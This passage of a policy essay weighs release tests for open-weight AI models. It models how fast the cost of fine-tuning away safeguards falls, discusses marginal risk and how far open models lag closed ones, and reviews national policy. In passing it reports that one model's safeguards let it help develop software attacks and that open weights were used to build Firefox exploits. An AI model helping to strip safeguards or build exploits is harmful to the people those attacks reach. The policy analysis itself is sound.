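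Benefits also play no part in the GDPR test for whether data are personal. This is reasonable because failing the test does not forbid publication. The GDPR then applies, and other parts of the law weigh the competing interests. If failing a release test meant an automatic ban, few capable models could be released, since almost any of them could help somebody do some harm. A legislator would have to decide separately what happens when a model fails. NTIA's options include stopping distribution altogether, letting the public use the model only through a hosted service, and giving the weights to vetted researchers.

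### How long an expensive attack stays expensive

Even a well-designed test can give an answer that soon goes out of date. Suppose an attack costs *C* today, an attacker can spend *A*, and the cost halves every *h* months. After *t* months the cost is *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*). Setting this equal to *A* gives the time at which the attack comes within reach:

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/*A*)

If *C* is $1,000,000, *A* is $10,000 and *h* is 6, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes about 6.64 halvings, or 40 months. These numbers are only illustrative. The table shows how much the answer depends on them, using the budgets of RAND's three weakest attacker classes and keeping the starting cost at $1,000,000.

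| Attacker's budget | Cost halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (OC1) | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| $10,000 (OC2) | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| $1,000,000 (OC3) | At once | At once | At once |

Making the attack twice as expensive at release adds only one halving period to the waiting time, which is six months in the middle column. If costs fall twice as fast as the assessor expected, the waiting time halves. An assessor should therefore worry more about *h* than about the exact cost today.

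Nobody has a good estimate of *h* for these attacks. In 2024 NTIA described the computing needed for fine-tuning as "continually shrinking", without giving a rate. Price comparisons in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, show how widely estimates can vary. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, so the price halved about every three months. On tasks for which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, so the price halved in less than a month. These are the developers' advertised prices for running a model, which may fall faster than the cost of adding a new ability.

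The decline may not be smooth either. A published dataset could remove most of the cost overnight, while laboratory equipment may hardly get cheaper.

A regulator can also use the formula to work out how much an attack must cost at release. If that cost halves every six months, it would have to start at about $10.5 billion to stay above an attacker's $10,000 budget for ten years. Training a model from scratch would cost less. On these assumptions, no open release could stay safe for ten years, so the regulator would have to choose a shorter period and accept that the weights will remain available after it ends.

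Brännvall and colleagues raise a similar problem for personal data. The EDPB requires assessors to consider foreseeable developments but does not explain how to do so for a release that cannot be withdrawn. One answer is to test with a stronger attacker than the one expected. Such a test covers attackers with more money or information, but may not cover those with a better method. The other answer is a mathematical guarantee against every attacker, such as differential privacy. Developers have no such guarantee for dangerous abilities. Filtering the training data probably comes closest, but researchers have shown only that it withstands some of the attacks they tried.

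### What other models already make possible

A model that would fail the test on its own may still add little danger if people can already download something equally capable. NTIA calls the added danger "marginal risk", and counts a risk only if it meets three conditions:

- open weights increase it compared with closed weights;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and less capable AI models;
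- future releases would add to what published models already make possible.

As in the EDPB's thought experiment about removing one person's records, harm that someone could have done without the new model would not count against its release.

The best argument for allowing many releases is that banning a model no better than those already online would take it away from honest users and barely inconvenience criminals. The EU's Code of Practice applies the same reasoning to theft by lifting the security commitment for models less capable than an openly released model.

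But NTIA also warns that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. Small additions can accumulate. Ten releases, each 10% better than the last at some dangerous task, would multiply the ability by about 2.6, even though each developer could truthfully say its model added little. A regulator could prevent this by comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the models people could download two years earlier.

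The baseline already includes some dangerous help. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software attacks. A developer whose model is weaker at this could reasonably claim a low marginal risk. The strictest testing should apply to a model that would become the best open one at hacking, since its developer could not reasonably make that claim. Even then, NTIA points out that most of the evidence comes from models already released and cannot be used to measure the risk a future model will add.

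### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release also depends on how soon somebody else would publish an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched or exceeded its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

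The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months on 16 October, based on GLM-5.3, but Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, even by accident, so the private results may be more realistic. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

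NTIA called this gap the "policymaking runway" because officials who see a dangerous ability in a closed model know that open models may soon have it. AISI says the gap also helps defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A few months may be enough to update a web browser but not to replace old equipment in a hospital or pass a law.

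A short gap also weakens the case for holding back any single model. In the earlier example, an attacker with $10,000 could afford an attack on the published weights after 40 months. If another developer publishes a model after six months that has the same ability without fine-tuning, the attacker will use that model instead, and the first release will have made a difference for at most six months. But every developer can make this argument, and it depends on the others continuing to publish. A rule that covered all developers could delay the ability for much longer than one company's restraint could.

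### The benefits, and the trouble with national rules

In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option open. That was reasonable at the time, when no open model could do what GLM-5.3 has since done to Firefox.

Open models have benefits that a closed service cannot fully match. Users get privacy, customisation and a model that the provider cannot change or withdraw. AISI, whose job includes warning about dangerous models, needs open weights for some of its safety research. Tech Policy Press adds that open models promote competition by letting businesses adapt them to specialised uses.

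Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and naturally chose appealing examples, but they are still good evidence that commercial providers leave some needs unmet. They also suggest that a release test could preserve most of the benefits of open models, because a cassava model would easily pass. The hard cases are the largest general models, where the benefits and the dangers come from the same abilities.

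A test in one country might only change whose models people use. Just Security observes that most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build a leading model, and it expects restrictions on American open models to send these users to Chinese ones. NTIA likewise thought that restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement. This is a serious objection to a national ban while the best open models are Chinese, but that could change. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights.

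The US government has mostly moved away from restrictions. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In November, officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use without new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

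*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the White House also planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI. An exemption may save small developers some money, but it is hard to justify for a model close to the most capable open ones, because review before release matters most when the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but supports requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

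### Publishing later

A developer that is unsure about the test can wait. Waiting delays the benefits of a release, but the developer can still publish later, and it can't undo a release. In the meantime, it could sell access to the model while outsiders try to fine-tune it for harm and defenders use it to repair their systems, then publish the weights if the results are good. NTIA describes staged releases of this kind, in which the research between stages can take weeks to years.

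Z.ai similarly held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 to finish its safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By the end of October, the model was available to download and Epoch AI's researchers had used it to produce the Firefox attacks. A delay protects the public only if the developer fixes the problems its tests find or is willing to keep the weights closed.
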